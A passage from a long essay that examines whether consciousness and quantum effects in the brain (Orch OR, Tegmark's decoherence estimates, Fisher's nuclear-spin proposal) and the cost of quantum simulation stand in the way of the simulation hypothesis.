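Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons. It identifies consciousness with a kind of unity in a physical system, roughly how much the parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Consciousness therefore depends on the physical machine, not the program it runs. Defenders of the theory argue that an ordinary computer has very little of this unity, whatever program it runs, because each of its transistors directly affects only a few others. If they are right, a simulation of every molecule in the brain would be no more conscious than a simulation of its neurons.

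Both views reject substrate independence, so unlimited computing power would not answer them, though it would answer the objection that the simulations need too much of it. That objection implies that civilizations don't run the simulations, whereas if Searle is right, they might run trillions of them, full of figures who discuss their feelings but have none. Anyone who does have feelings could then conclude that he isn't one of those figures.

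Under Tononi's theory, a silicon machine could still be conscious if its physical parts influenced one another as neurons do. A civilization that accepted the theory could build artificial brains of this kind and connect them to a simulated world. The hardware needed for each person would then depend on the number of physical parts in such a brain, and faster processors running ordinary programs would not reduce it.

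## Whether the brain depends on quantum states

Every brain depends on quantum mechanics, as all chemistry does, but a simulator can store the resulting reaction speeds as ordinary numbers. The quantum objection requires brains to keep information in long-lived superpositions or compute by making amplitudes cancel. Such brains would be much harder to simulate, because a table of reaction speeds could not replace their quantum state.

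Some enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, use quantum tunnelling, in which a hydrogen nucleus crosses an energy barrier without having enough energy to go over it. The reaction runs faster than classical physics would allow, but a model of the cell only has to include the faster rate.

Migrating birds may use entangled electrons to sense the Earth's magnetic field. According to the leading account, light striking a protein in the eye produces a radical pair, two molecules with one unpaired electron each. The spins of the two electrons are entangled, and the pair oscillates between two joint spin states in a way that depends on its angle to the field. The two states lead to different chemical products, so the mix of products changes as the bird turns its head. The entangled state would be useful to the bird, but a simulator could calculate the mix for each angle once, from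 the two electrons and the nuclei near them, and look it up from then on. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, accept that quantum effects can have a function in living things, but point out that this doesn't make them part of what produces experience.

### How long a superposition lasts in a neuron

Decoherence should be fast in warm, wet tissue. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how fast. He considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through the membrane of its axon, the long fibre that carries its signals. Tegmark estimated that about a million ions enter a typical axon this way. In the superposition, those ions are both inside and outside the membrane, in positions roughly 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart.

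A water molecule that bounces off one of these ions leaves in a direction that depends on where the ion was. The collision therefore leaves a record of the ion's position in the surroundings, and one such record is enough to destroy the superposition of the whole neuron. If N ions each collide with something Λ times a second, the superposition lasts about

τ = 1/(N·Λ)

seconds. A single ion collides roughly every 10^-14 seconds. With a million of them, τ is about 10^-20 seconds, or a hundredth of a billionth of a billionth of a second. Even without collisions, the electrical pull of nearby ions would destroy the superposition in about 10^-19 seconds.

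The brain's processes take between 10^-3 and 10^-1 seconds. The superposition disappears 10^17 times faster than even the fastest of these, so it hardly matters that Tegmark's approximations were crude. He concluded that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating neurons classically. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, also finds that superpositions in the brain would vanish far too quickly to affect thought.

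Tegmark adds that a better-shielded quantum system elsewhere in the brain would not make consciousness quantum either. If experience corresponds to patterns of neurons firing, the shielded system can affect experience only by affecting neurons, and it decoheres as soon as it does. This seems right about experience, but it doesn't rule out quantum computing in the brain. A quantum computer also loses its superpositions when someone reads out the answer, but by then it has finished the computation. Something in a neuron might compute this way if it could stay isolated for long enough.

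### Gravity and microtubules

Penrose and Hameroff think that microtubules can perform quantum computations. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for cargo, and they are made of many copies of a protein called tubulin. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), each tubulin can be in a superposition of two shapes and so act as a qubit, and large numbers of entangled tubulins compute together.

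In standard quantum mechanics, such a state would last until its surroundings disturbed it. Penrose believes that gravity would end it anyway. Mass in two positions at once would curve spacetime in two ways at once, and he proposes that this can last only for a time of about

t = ħ/E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational energy of the separation between the two positions. The superposition then collapses to one alternative. In Orch OR, each such collapse is a moment of experience. This would require a change to quantum theory itself, and there is no direct evidence for it.

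More mass in superposition means a larger E_G and a quicker collapse. Hameroff and Penrose originally set t at 25 milliseconds to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second that they associated with consciousness. A collapse in that time requires about 2×10^10 tubulins. As Ma and Wang recount, since 2014 the theory has also included collapses after only 10^-7 seconds. The shorter time is easier to protect from decoherence, but about 10^15 tubulins must then share one quantum state, roughly one in ten thousand of those in the brain. Collapses would also happen ten million times a second, and the theory needs a further mechanism to turn them into thoughts that last tenths of a second. Hameroff and Penrose suggest slow beats between fast oscillations of slightly different frequencies.

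Tegmark also calculated how long a superposition would last in a microtubule. He considered a kink, a boundary between two stretches of the tube with opposite electrical polarization, in a superposition of two places. The kink carries about a thousand units of charge, and the nearest ion alone would destroy the superposition in 10^-13 seconds. A kink takes about 5×10^-7 seconds to travel along a short microtubule, which is millions of times longer than the superposition would last.

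Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied to Tegmark in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002). They accepted his result for neurons but objected that his model of microtubules differed from theirs. In Orch OR the superposition is between two shapes of a tubulin, and they took the atomic nuclei in the two shapes to be only about the width of a nucleus apart, roughly a ten-millionth of the 24 nanometres Tegmark had assumed. The motion of a nearby ion depends much less on which position the nuclei are in when the positions are so close together. They also treated a tubulin as an electric dipole, with a positive and a negative end, and allowed for water weakening electric forces. With these changes, they calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. To reach 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds, they supposed that a protein gel and ordered layers of water keep stray ions hundreds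 of nanometres away from bundles of microtubules.

They also found that Tegmark's formula gives shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, whereas real quantum states last longer in the cold. This happens because he assumed the smallest possible uncertainty in the ions' positions, which favours long-lived superpositions. That assumption makes the formula misleading near absolute zero, but it is a poor reason to expect longer lifetimes at body temperature.

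The longer lifetimes also have problems. The tiny separation accounts for about seven of the eight or nine factors of ten between 10^-13 seconds and the new figure. It is hard to see how the rest of the cell could respond to two shapes that differ by only the width of a nucleus. The recalculation also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while Orch OR needs billions of tubulins in superposition together, with many more ions around to disturb them. Without the gel, even 10^-4 seconds is 250 times shorter than the original 25 milliseconds, though it would be more than enough for the faster version if it held for the whole state. A later recalculation in *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10^-9 seconds when ions disturb a microtubule and 10^-16 seconds for a dipole interaction.

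*Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) suggests that, given the longer estimates of decoherence time, decoherence may be a weaker objection to Orch OR than other evidence against the theory. Critics also doubt, for example, that microtubules can vibrate in step as strongly as the theory requires.

### Experiments on anaesthetics and microtubules

If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, anaesthetics should work by disturbing those states, and more potent anaesthetics should disturb them more. Drugs that stabilize microtubules should also make an animal harder to anaesthetize. Researchers have tested some of these predictions, mostly outside living brains.

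Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and can pass the energy to a nearby molecule. In 2023 Kalra and colleagues found that the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres along isolated microtubules, further than they would expect if it hopped from one molecule to the next. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. The effect is in the predicted direction, but it is small. Even without an anaesthetic, the energy travels less than the length of a single tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres, while Orch OR needs a quantum state that extends over billions of tubulins.

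In 2024 Babcock and colleagues reported superradiance, in which many molecules release light together faster than they would separately, in large networks of tryptophan, including those in microtubules. The finding shows that tens of thousands of molecules can cooperate at room temperature, but not that they store or process information, or that anything of the kind happens in a living brain. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes the obvious next step, testing whether anaesthetics weaken the effect in proportion to the dose.

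Khan, Huang and colleagues reported the best-known animal experiment in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They gave eight male rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilizes microtubules and reaches the brain, and timed how long the rats took to lose the reflex to roll back onto their feet under the anesthetic isoflurane. The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after receiving the drug, and seven of the eight were slower. The people timing them did not know which injections contained the drug.

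Each rat served as its own control, with all its sessions on the drug coming after its sessions without it. This order is a weakness because rats can become slower to lose consciousness with repeated anaesthesia. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, though over a longer series. Khan and colleagues estimated that repetition could account for about 40 seconds of the difference and considered this too little to explain it. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 to 43 seconds, so repetition might explain most or all of this smaller difference.

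Other studies provide some support. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the effect using other drugs that act on microtubules. In an earlier study, breast cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilizing drugs needed more opioid painkillers during surgery, but not more anaesthetic.

If the effect is real, it would show that microtubules influence anaesthesia, but they could do so without any special quantum states. Neurons use microtubules to transport supplies and adjust their connections, so a drug that stabilizes microtubules could alter signalling in ordinary chemical ways. Isoflurane also has conventional targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* describes mice with one altered amino acid in a channel that releases calcium inside cells. Isoflurane no longer activated the altered channel, and the mice were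 more resistant to the anaesthetic.

In 2022 Kerskens and López-Pérez scanned the brains of awake volunteers with an unusual MRI sequence and found a signal, in time with the heartbeat, that they attributed to entangled nuclear spins. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, calls this direct physical evidence of a large entangled state in the living brain. Critics reply that each heartbeat moves blood and brain tissue, which could produce a similar signal without entanglement. Ma and Wang found no published independent replication.

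### Nuclear spins as a quantum memory

In 2015, the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that the brain could store quantum information in the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms. Each spin has two basic states and barely responds to electric fields, so the jostling ions that destroy Tegmark's superpositions would hardly affect it.

In Fisher's proposal, enzymes acting on phosphate compounds entangle the spins of pairs of phosphorus nuclei. The phosphates then combine with calcium into clusters called Posner molecules, each containing six phosphorus nuclei. Entangled clusters drift into different neurons. Whether two clusters bind depends on their spins, and binding makes them release calcium, which triggers the release of neurotransmitter. Entanglement between the clusters could thus make two neurons signal together.

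Estimates of how long the spins would stay entangled vary widely. *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* cites models in which coherence lasts for hours. In 2018, Player and Hore included the magnetic interactions within a cluster in their calculation and found that the entanglement would probably last less than a second. Nobody has directly observed entanglement between the spins of a Posner molecule, in a test tube or in an animal.

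The proposal does make an unusual prediction. Isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry but different nuclei, so if nuclear spin matters to the brain, swapping isotopes should change behaviour. Experimenters have tried this with three elements:

- **Lithium.** Delacour, Deline and colleagues (2025), in *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity*, review several rat studies that found differences. In one of them, only lithium-6 counteracted the hyperactivity that ketamine causes, although both isotopes reached similar levels in the blood.
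- **Xenon.** A 2018 study in mice found that xenon isotopes with nuclear spin are weaker anaesthetics than those without it.
- **Calcium.** A 2020 study found no difference. Removing calcium from the fluid in the brains of mice deepened anaesthesia, and adding back calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, reversed this no better or worse than calcium-40, which has none.

The calcium result counts against Fisher's proposal, and the lithium results don't clearly support it. Lithium can enter Posner clusters, and the two isotopes have different effects on how much calcium isolated mitochondria can store. But lithium-7 has the larger effect on mitochondria, whereas lithium-6 had the larger effect on the hyperactive rats. Delacour and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether the difference in storage changes signalling in living neurons.

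Even a reliable isotope effect might not involve quantum memory. The isotopes' different masses could cause it, or their spins could affect radical pairs, as a magnetic field does in the bird's eye. Theorists have proposed radical-pair explanations for both the lithium and xenon effects. If these explanations are right, a simulator could handle the brain like the bird's compass, by storing the reaction yields.

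### Whether thinking needs a quantum explanation

*Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) compares explaining thought by quantum effects to explaining bird flight by the bonds between atoms in feathers. Those bonds make feathers possible, but the feathers' geometry, stiffness and strength explain the flight. The paper makes the same point about the transistors in an ordinary computer.

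Litt and colleagues argue partly from the timing of neural signals. Recording when a neuron fires to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information in its signals, and even the exceptionally precise hearing of barn owls works on a scale of microseconds. Quantum events that are much shorter average out as noise. They concede that a quantum event in one ion channel might explain why a neuron fired at a particular moment, but a simulator can imitate such events with random numbers, just as it imitates thermal noise.

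They also doubt that evolution could have built a quantum computer out of warm tissue. An ordinary computer protects a bit from errors by keeping several copies. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so engineers must spread the information over many entangled qubits and check for errors indirectly. It would be strange for such a scheme to evolve without a large benefit, and a quantum algorithm may offer none on small problems. For example, they compare a method that takes 9000×n^7 steps on a problem of size n with one that takes 2^n. The exponential method takes fewer steps for every n from 2 to 53.

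They also argue, less convincingly, that microtubules exist throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, so Penrose and Hameroff's theory would suggest that carrots and rutabagas are conscious or perform quantum computation. But plants also have ion channels, and nobody concludes from this that ion channels are irrelevant to the brain. The important question is how neurons use the parts they share with other cells. The objection does show that Penrose and Hameroff need to explain what neurons do differently with their microtubules.

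Litt and colleagues limit their conclusion to information processing. The conclusion extends to consciousness only if consciousness plays some part in that processing. Someone could accept all their arguments and still think that quantum states produce experience without affecting anything a person does.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Litt and colleagues also claim that no mental ability calls for a quantum explanation. Penrose disagrees, and his main example is mathematical insight. He argues, building on a 1961 paper by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, that Gödel's theorem shows human understanding to be something no algorithm can reproduce. The argument goes roughly like this:

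1. Suppose that some algorithm F can establish exactly the mathematical truths that human mathematicians can.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about F that is true, but that F cannot prove, provided F is consistent.
3. A mathematician who understands F can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.

The problem is in step 3. The mathematician can see that G is true *if F is consistent*, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything that human mathematicians can work out, and it might be so complicated that nobody could ever check whether it is consistent. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument"*, say both sides of this debate accept that either human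 mathematical thought is inconsistent or part of it is non-algorithmic. That leaves out the possibility that people follow a consistent algorithm without being able to establish that it is consistent.

A brain simulation would calculate which neurons fire, so it would not have to be a machine for proving theorems. A simulated mathematician would arrive at Gödel's theorem, or make mistakes, in much the same way as a real one. To show that this is impossible, Penrose needs neurons to depend on physics that no algorithm can simulate. He therefore has to suppose that the collapses in Orch OR are non-computable rather than merely random, and no experiment on microtubules provides evidence for or against that.

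### From the mathematician to the universe

In their 2025 paper, Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and Marino apply similar reasoning to physics as a whole. Besides Gödel's theorem, they rely on Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently rich formal system cannot define truth for its own statements, and on Gregory Chaitin's proof that such a system cannot settle statements above a certain complexity. They call the non-algorithmic element in nature an "external truth predicate" and conclude that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible.

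They support this with undecidable problems from physics. One concerns the spectral gap, the minimum energy needed to excite a material out of its lowest-energy state. No algorithm can decide for every material whether there is a gap. But the proof concerns idealized materials of unlimited size, and a computer with enough time can calculate the energies of any finite block to any precision. Brains are finite, so the result doesn't show that anything in them is uncomputable. Redden's reply also applies to the other undecidable problems: a computer can carry out rules without being able to prove everything about their results.

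In their 2026 defence, Faizal and colleagues answer a different critic, Khan (2026), who praised the original paper in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* but worried that readers would take non-algorithmic understanding to be something human minds add to the world. Faizal and colleagues reply that they mean reality itself, independent of any observer. They say the usual objection to Penrose, that people might reason inconsistently, does not affect them because reality cannot be inconsistent.

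That doesn't answer Redden's objection, which the defence never mentions. A universe can be consistent and run on computable rules while some truths about it remain unprovable, as in the Game of Life. The defence also states that the argument does not depend on Orch OR. Doubts about microtubules therefore don't affect the argument, but without Orch OR it lacks the link to the brain that it would need to show that people can't be simulated.

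### What each theory would require of a simulator

The evidence suggests that quantum mechanics matters to the brain only through chemistry, including tunnelling and radical pairs. If so, simulating a person requires no quantum computation, because the simulator can store the reaction rates and yields.

Fisher's proposal might not add much to the computation needed. Describing the six phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule takes 2^6, or 64, amplitudes, and describing an entangled pair of molecules takes 4,096. An ordinary computer could track huge numbers of such pairs, and it would fail only if entanglement spread through large groups of molecules. A hundred entangled molecules have 600 spins and need about 4×10^180 amplitudes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. At worst, then, the simulation would need a quantum computer, which could hold the same state in 600 qubits.

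If Orch OR is right, simulating a person would take a lot of computing resources even on a quantum computer. Even if the collapses are random, with probabilities that a computer can calculate, each person would need at least 2×10^10 qubits, one for every tubulin in the slow version of the theory, and about 10^15 in the fast version. Calculating the collapses might still not produce experience, because Orch OR identifies experience with the physical collapse itself. The simulators might therefore need hardware in which similar collapses physically happen.

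If Penrose is right that the brain depends on non-computable collapses of quantum states, no computer could simulate a person faithfully. A quantum computer would not help, because it can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary computer but cannot solve uncomputable ones. The simulators would have to build devices that use the same physics as the brain and connect them to a simulated world.

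## The cost of computing an exact quantum state

The second premise of the quantum objection is that the resources needed to compute a brain's quantum state grow exponentially with the number of particles. This is true for an ordinary computer that writes out every amplitude. Other methods can need fewer resources for some systems, and a quantum computer avoids the exponential growth.

### Counting amplitudes

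Computers usually use 16 bytes to store each amplitude, eight for each of the two real numbers that make up a complex number. Each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, and so doubles the memory needed.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 bytes |
| 2 | 4 | 64 bytes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 50 | 10^15 | 16 petabytes |
| 300 | 2×10^90 | 3×10^91 bytes |

*A quantum circuit simulator and its applications on Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* reports that storing the exact state of 50 qubits requires slightly more than 16 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is about a million gigabytes), which is more than most supercomputers have.

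The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a list for 300 qubits has about twenty billion amplitudes for every atom. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter and radiation in the observable universe could store about 10^90 bits. That memory would run out at about 299 qubits with one bit per amplitude, or at about 292 with the usual 128 bits. Lloyd's estimate rises to 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information, which is enough for about a hundred more qubits.

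Adding forty qubits makes the list of amplitudes about a trillion times longer, enough to use up nearly all the spare capacity in Bostrom's estimate for a planet-sized computer.

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and would contain about 1.4×10^26 atoms if it were all water. Suppose each atom were a single qubit, which greatly understates the problem because an atom's electrons can be in many more than two states. The number of amplitudes would be 2 to the power of 1.4×10^26, or roughly a 1 followed by 4.2×10^25 zeros. Printing just this number, at 3,000 digits a sheet, would take a stack of paper about 150 light years high. Because each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, a computer made of a trillion universes could handle only about forty more qubits than a computer made of one.

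### States with shorter descriptions

The full list is the worst case. Without entanglement, the brain's list would shrink to about 3×10^26 numbers. Most real systems fall between these extremes, and physicists have several ways of shortening the list.

Some amplitudes are always zero, so the computer can leave them out. *Towards practical and massively parallel quantum computing emulation for quantum chemistry* gives 24 electrons in 24 orbitals as the limit of exact calculation on supercomputers. An orbital is one of the patterns in which an electron can spread around a molecule, and it has room for one electron of each spin. The 24 orbitals therefore have 48 places to fill or leave empty, with about 280 trillion combinations. But the number of electrons is fixed, and if 12 of them have each spin, only 7.3 trillion combinations are possible. Leaving out the rest makes the list of amplitudes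 nearly forty times shorter, about the same reduction as removing five qubits.

Limited entanglement reduces the computation far more. If a row of qubits is divided at any point and the two sides are not entangled, one description of each side is enough. If they are entangled, the state is a sum of several paired descriptions, and the number of pairs needed is called the bond dimension, χ. For n qubits, the computing time grows roughly as n·χ^3, which is manageable while χ stays small. In the worst case, χ is 2^(n/2), and the computing time grows exponentially with n.

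*Benchmarking highly entangled states on a 60-atom analogue quantum simulator* measured how quickly this can happen. The experimenters drove rows of atoms into highly entangled states and worked out how large χ had to be for an ordinary computer to match the experiment's accuracy. For 60 atoms, χ had to be 3,400. A description of that size contains about 1.4 billion numbers, while a general state of 60 qubits has about 10^18 amplitudes. The required χ kept rising as the experimenters added atoms, with no sign of levelling off.

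An exact description of a living brain's quantum state probably has no short form, because decoherence keeps entangling the brain with its surroundings. Approximate descriptions can be shorter, and chemists routinely use them for molecules whose exact states nobody could write down.

A simulator short of memory can also avoid storing the list. The amplitude for a given outcome is a sum of contributions, one for each path the system could have taken to it. A computer can calculate the contributions one at a time, adding each to a running total and then discarding it. The memory needed grows only modestly with the size of the system. Complexity theorists express this by saying that BQP, the class of problems a quantum computer can solve efficiently, lies inside PSPACE, the class an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Lance Fortnow mentions this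 containment in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

The obstacle is time, so the popular comparison with the number of atoms in the universe is slightly misleading. A process that branches in two 400 times has more than 10^120 paths, and Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

### The sign problem

Quantum Monte Carlo methods estimate the properties of a quantum system by sampling, much as pollsters estimate an election result without asking every voter. They rewrite the system, usually one in equilibrium, as a sum over ordinary arrangements of its parts, each with a weight. If all the weights are positive, the computer can draw arrangements at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, instead of adding up every term. A few million draws may then give an accurate answer for a system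 with more possible arrangements than there are atoms in the universe.

For many systems some of the weights are negative or complex, and a computer cannot draw an arrangement with a probability of minus one fifth. It can ignore the signs while drawing and put them back afterwards, but then it has to find a small difference between two large totals. If the positive weights add up to 1,000,001 and the negative ones to 1,000,000, the right answer is 1. A sample that estimates each total to within a tenth of a percent is off by about a thousand, so the result is useless.

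The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. In the hard cases, the difference between the positive and negative totals also shrinks exponentially relative to the totals as the system grows, which is known as the sign problem. If that relative difference halves with each added particle, each particle quadruples the number of draws needed, and a hundred particles multiply it by about 10^60.

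In *Because you asked*, Aaronson finds the sign problem unsurprising, since quantum mechanics is a version of probability theory that allows negative and complex numbers. He is surprised by how often the method avoids it. Physicists can sometimes describe the same system with different variables that make all the weights positive. This raises the question of whether some systems have a sign problem that no such change can remove.

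### Ringel and Kovrizhin's theorem

For some systems, a change of variables cannot work if it is local, meaning that each new variable combines only a few neighbouring parts of the system. *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (Ringel and Kovrizhin, 2017) considered such changes for certain fractional quantum Hall states, which form in thin layers at very low temperatures, typically in a strong magnetic field. In these states, heat can flow at right angles to the direction from hot to cold, and ripples run around the edge in one direction only.

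The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some local change of variables makes every weight positive or zero. The calculation then moves from each step to the next using a table of real numbers. Such a table treats both directions alike, so every ripple running one way along an edge must have a partner running the other way. Ringel and Kovrizhin show that the partner would have to be on the same edge. But the ripples on each edge run only one way, so no such change of variables exists.

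Ringel and Kovrizhin's result has limits. A non-local change of variables can always remove the signs, although finding it generally takes exponential resources. They also set aside some non-local versions of the Monte Carlo method and did not try to rule out every classical algorithm. They call the search for a general obstacle to classical simulation "a rather ill-defined task". Their paper does not discuss whether we live in a simulation.

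The University of Oxford's press text, *Gravitational twists help theoretical physicists shed light on quantum complexity* (2017), opens with the question of whether we are living in a computer simulation and suggests that the new work may have found a way to approach the answer. It adds that just storing the information about a few hundred electrons would take a memory built from more atoms than the universe contains. This is the same calculation as in the 300-qubit row above. It was familiar long before 2017, and the theorem neither proves it nor depends on it. But because it followed the question about simulation, it looked like the reason to answer no, and a headline that Aaronson quotes read "proof we are NOT living in a simulation".

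Aaronson gives four separate reasons why the headline doesn't follow, and thinks that any one of them would be fatal:

- The theorem is about one method and local changes of variables, while a simulator could use any algorithm.
- Nobody can at present prove that all classical algorithms fail.
- The simulators might have a quantum computer.
- They might have a classical one and a great deal of patience, since the inhabitants would not notice if each of their seconds took a trillion years.

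The last reply does little to support Bostrom's argument, which needs civilizations to finish simulating enormous numbers of histories. Extra time also adds few qubits, because each one doubles the computation. Taking a trillion years to simulate each second slows the simulation by a factor of about 3×10^19, which allows only about 65 more qubits.

Bostrom suggests that simulators could fake the results, if necessary by altering instrument readings. This is a good answer when the quantum system is a chip of cold metal, because nobody needs the chip to have experiences. It would not work for a brain if premise 1 is true, because a brain with a faked quantum state would contain no conscious person. The relevant reply to the full objection is that simulators could use a quantum computer.

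### Letting one quantum system imitate another

The idea of using one quantum system to simulate another goes back to Richard Feynman, who argued in a lecture published in 1982 that anyone who wants to simulate nature had "better make it quantum mechanical". As *Extreme Quantum Advantage when Simulating Classical Systems with Long-Range Interaction* explains, a quantum system apparently does with ease what we find so hard to simulate. Three hundred atoms interact without using a list of 10^90 numbers, and 300 well-controlled qubits could do the same.

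Feynman left open how a general-purpose machine would do this for systems other than itself. In 1996 Lloyd showed how to do it for any system whose parts interact locally. His method uses the fact that the rule for the whole system, called its Hamiltonian, is a sum of small rules, H = H_1 + H_2 + … + H_m, each involving only a few parts. A row of n spins in which each affects only its neighbours has about n such rules.

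1. Assign one qubit to each spin and set the qubits to the starting state.
2. Divide the time to be simulated, t, into r short steps.
3. In each step, apply the small rules one after another. Each needs only a few gates, the elementary operations of a quantum computer, on two or three qubits.
4. Repeat this r times, then measure the qubits.

In symbols, the machine replaces the true evolution by a product of simple ones:

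e^(−iHt) ≈ (e^(−iH_1·t/r) · e^(−iH_2·t/r) · … · e^(−iH_m·t/r))^r

The two sides differ because in nature all the small rules act at once, and when they act in turn, their order matters. Similarly, a book tipped a quarter turn forwards and then a quarter turn to the left ends up in a different position than if it had been turned left first. With turns of one degree, the order makes almost no difference. The error in each step shrinks with the square of the step's length, so a step a tenth as long has a hundredth of the error. Covering the same time takes ten times as many steps, so the total error falls to a tenth.

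For a row of n spins simulated for a time t at a fixed accuracy, the number of gates in this simple version grows roughly as n^2·t^2. Doubling the number of spins therefore quadruples the number of gates, while on an ordinary computer it squares the length of the list of amplitudes. The method can also handle electric forces, which act between distant particles too, because n particles form only about n^2/2 pairs.

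Measuring a quantum computer gives only one outcome, not the full list of amplitudes. This is a problem for a physicist who wants the whole state, but simulators who want a person to live a life don't need the amplitudes. They might still want to see what the person is doing. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point out that arbitrary measurements would disturb a truly quantum simulation, but they regard our thoughts as essentially classical, which would make them much easier to read.

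They also note that Lloyd's recipe might not cover all of physics. Space and time might have no smallest scale, so that a finite region contains infinite detail, or gravity might go beyond quantum mechanics and require an even more powerful kind of computer. Neither is likely to matter in a neuron unless something like Penrose's theory is right.

### A quantum computer for one brain

The simplest useful description of a water molecule's electrons has seven orbitals with two spin states each, so it takes 14 qubits. An amount of water weighing as much as a brain contains about 4.7×10^25 molecules, which would take 6.6×10^26 qubits. An accurate description would need more orbitals, and the positions of the nuclei would take still more qubits, so 10^27 is a low round figure. These qubits would have to be almost error-free, and with current methods of error correction each could take hundreds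 or thousands of physical qubits, bringing the total to around 10^30.

Existing quantum computers have far fewer qubits than simulating a brain would require. Aaronson's *Updates!* describes a superconducting processor with 103 qubits. In 2025 a team at the California Institute of Technology trapped 6,100 atoms as qubits but did not run a computation on all of them. Even a machine with a million perfect qubits would have only one for every 10^21 needed to simulate the brain.

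A shortage of qubits need not stop a posthuman civilization, since 10^30 qubits is only about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the brain. The number of gates is a bigger obstacle. Electrons in molecules can shift in about 10^-17 seconds, so simulating one second of life takes roughly 10^17 steps. If each step needed only one gate for each of the 10^27 qubits, that would be 10^44 gates per second of life. If Bostrom's planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 quantum operations a second, it would need a hundred seconds to simulate each second of one person's life, and nearly 500 trillion years to simulate a human history.

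Known methods require more computation than this. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2026) cites a construction for electrons in three-dimensional matter whose gate count grows at least as fast as n^(5/3) for a given length of simulated time. With 10^27 qubits, this multiplies the 10^44 by another 10^18. A better method may exist for brains, where positive and negative charges mostly cancel over short distances. But even a modest polynomial gives an enormous number with 10^27 qubits, so an objector can give up the claim of exponential growth and still argue that exact quantum simulation takes too much computation. The amount required would be finite, however, and a civilization with far more than one planet's worth of computing might be able to supply it.

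### The unproven belief behind the exponential

For ordinary computers, premise 2 covers every possible algorithm, including those that don't work from a list of amplitudes. *QuEST and High Performance Simulation of Quantum Computers* says only that people believe the cost is exponential. A weaker and more basic conjecture is BPP ≠ BQP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer with access to random numbers can solve in polynomial time, and BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. If the two classes were equal, an ordinary computer could efficiently solve any yes-or-no problem that a quantum computer can.

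Good evidence suggests that quantum computers can efficiently do things that classical computers can't. They can factor large numbers in polynomial time, and despite decades of work, no one has found a classical method that does. Aaronson adds that quantum computers can sample from some probability distributions that no efficient classical algorithm can sample from exactly, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a series of increasingly powerful complexity classes) collapses, which few theorists expect.

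Nobody has proved that BPP and BQP differ. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE, which is also unproven. This is because P is contained in BPP, BPP in BQP, and BQP in PSPACE, so if P and PSPACE were the same class, all four would be the same.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous belief of this general kind, turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n statements, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether all the conditions can hold together. Trying every possibility takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, there is some fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least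 about 2^(cn) steps.

OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that beats this for every c. Fortnow gives its running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) as roughly 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. The exponent still grows almost as fast as n, but it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

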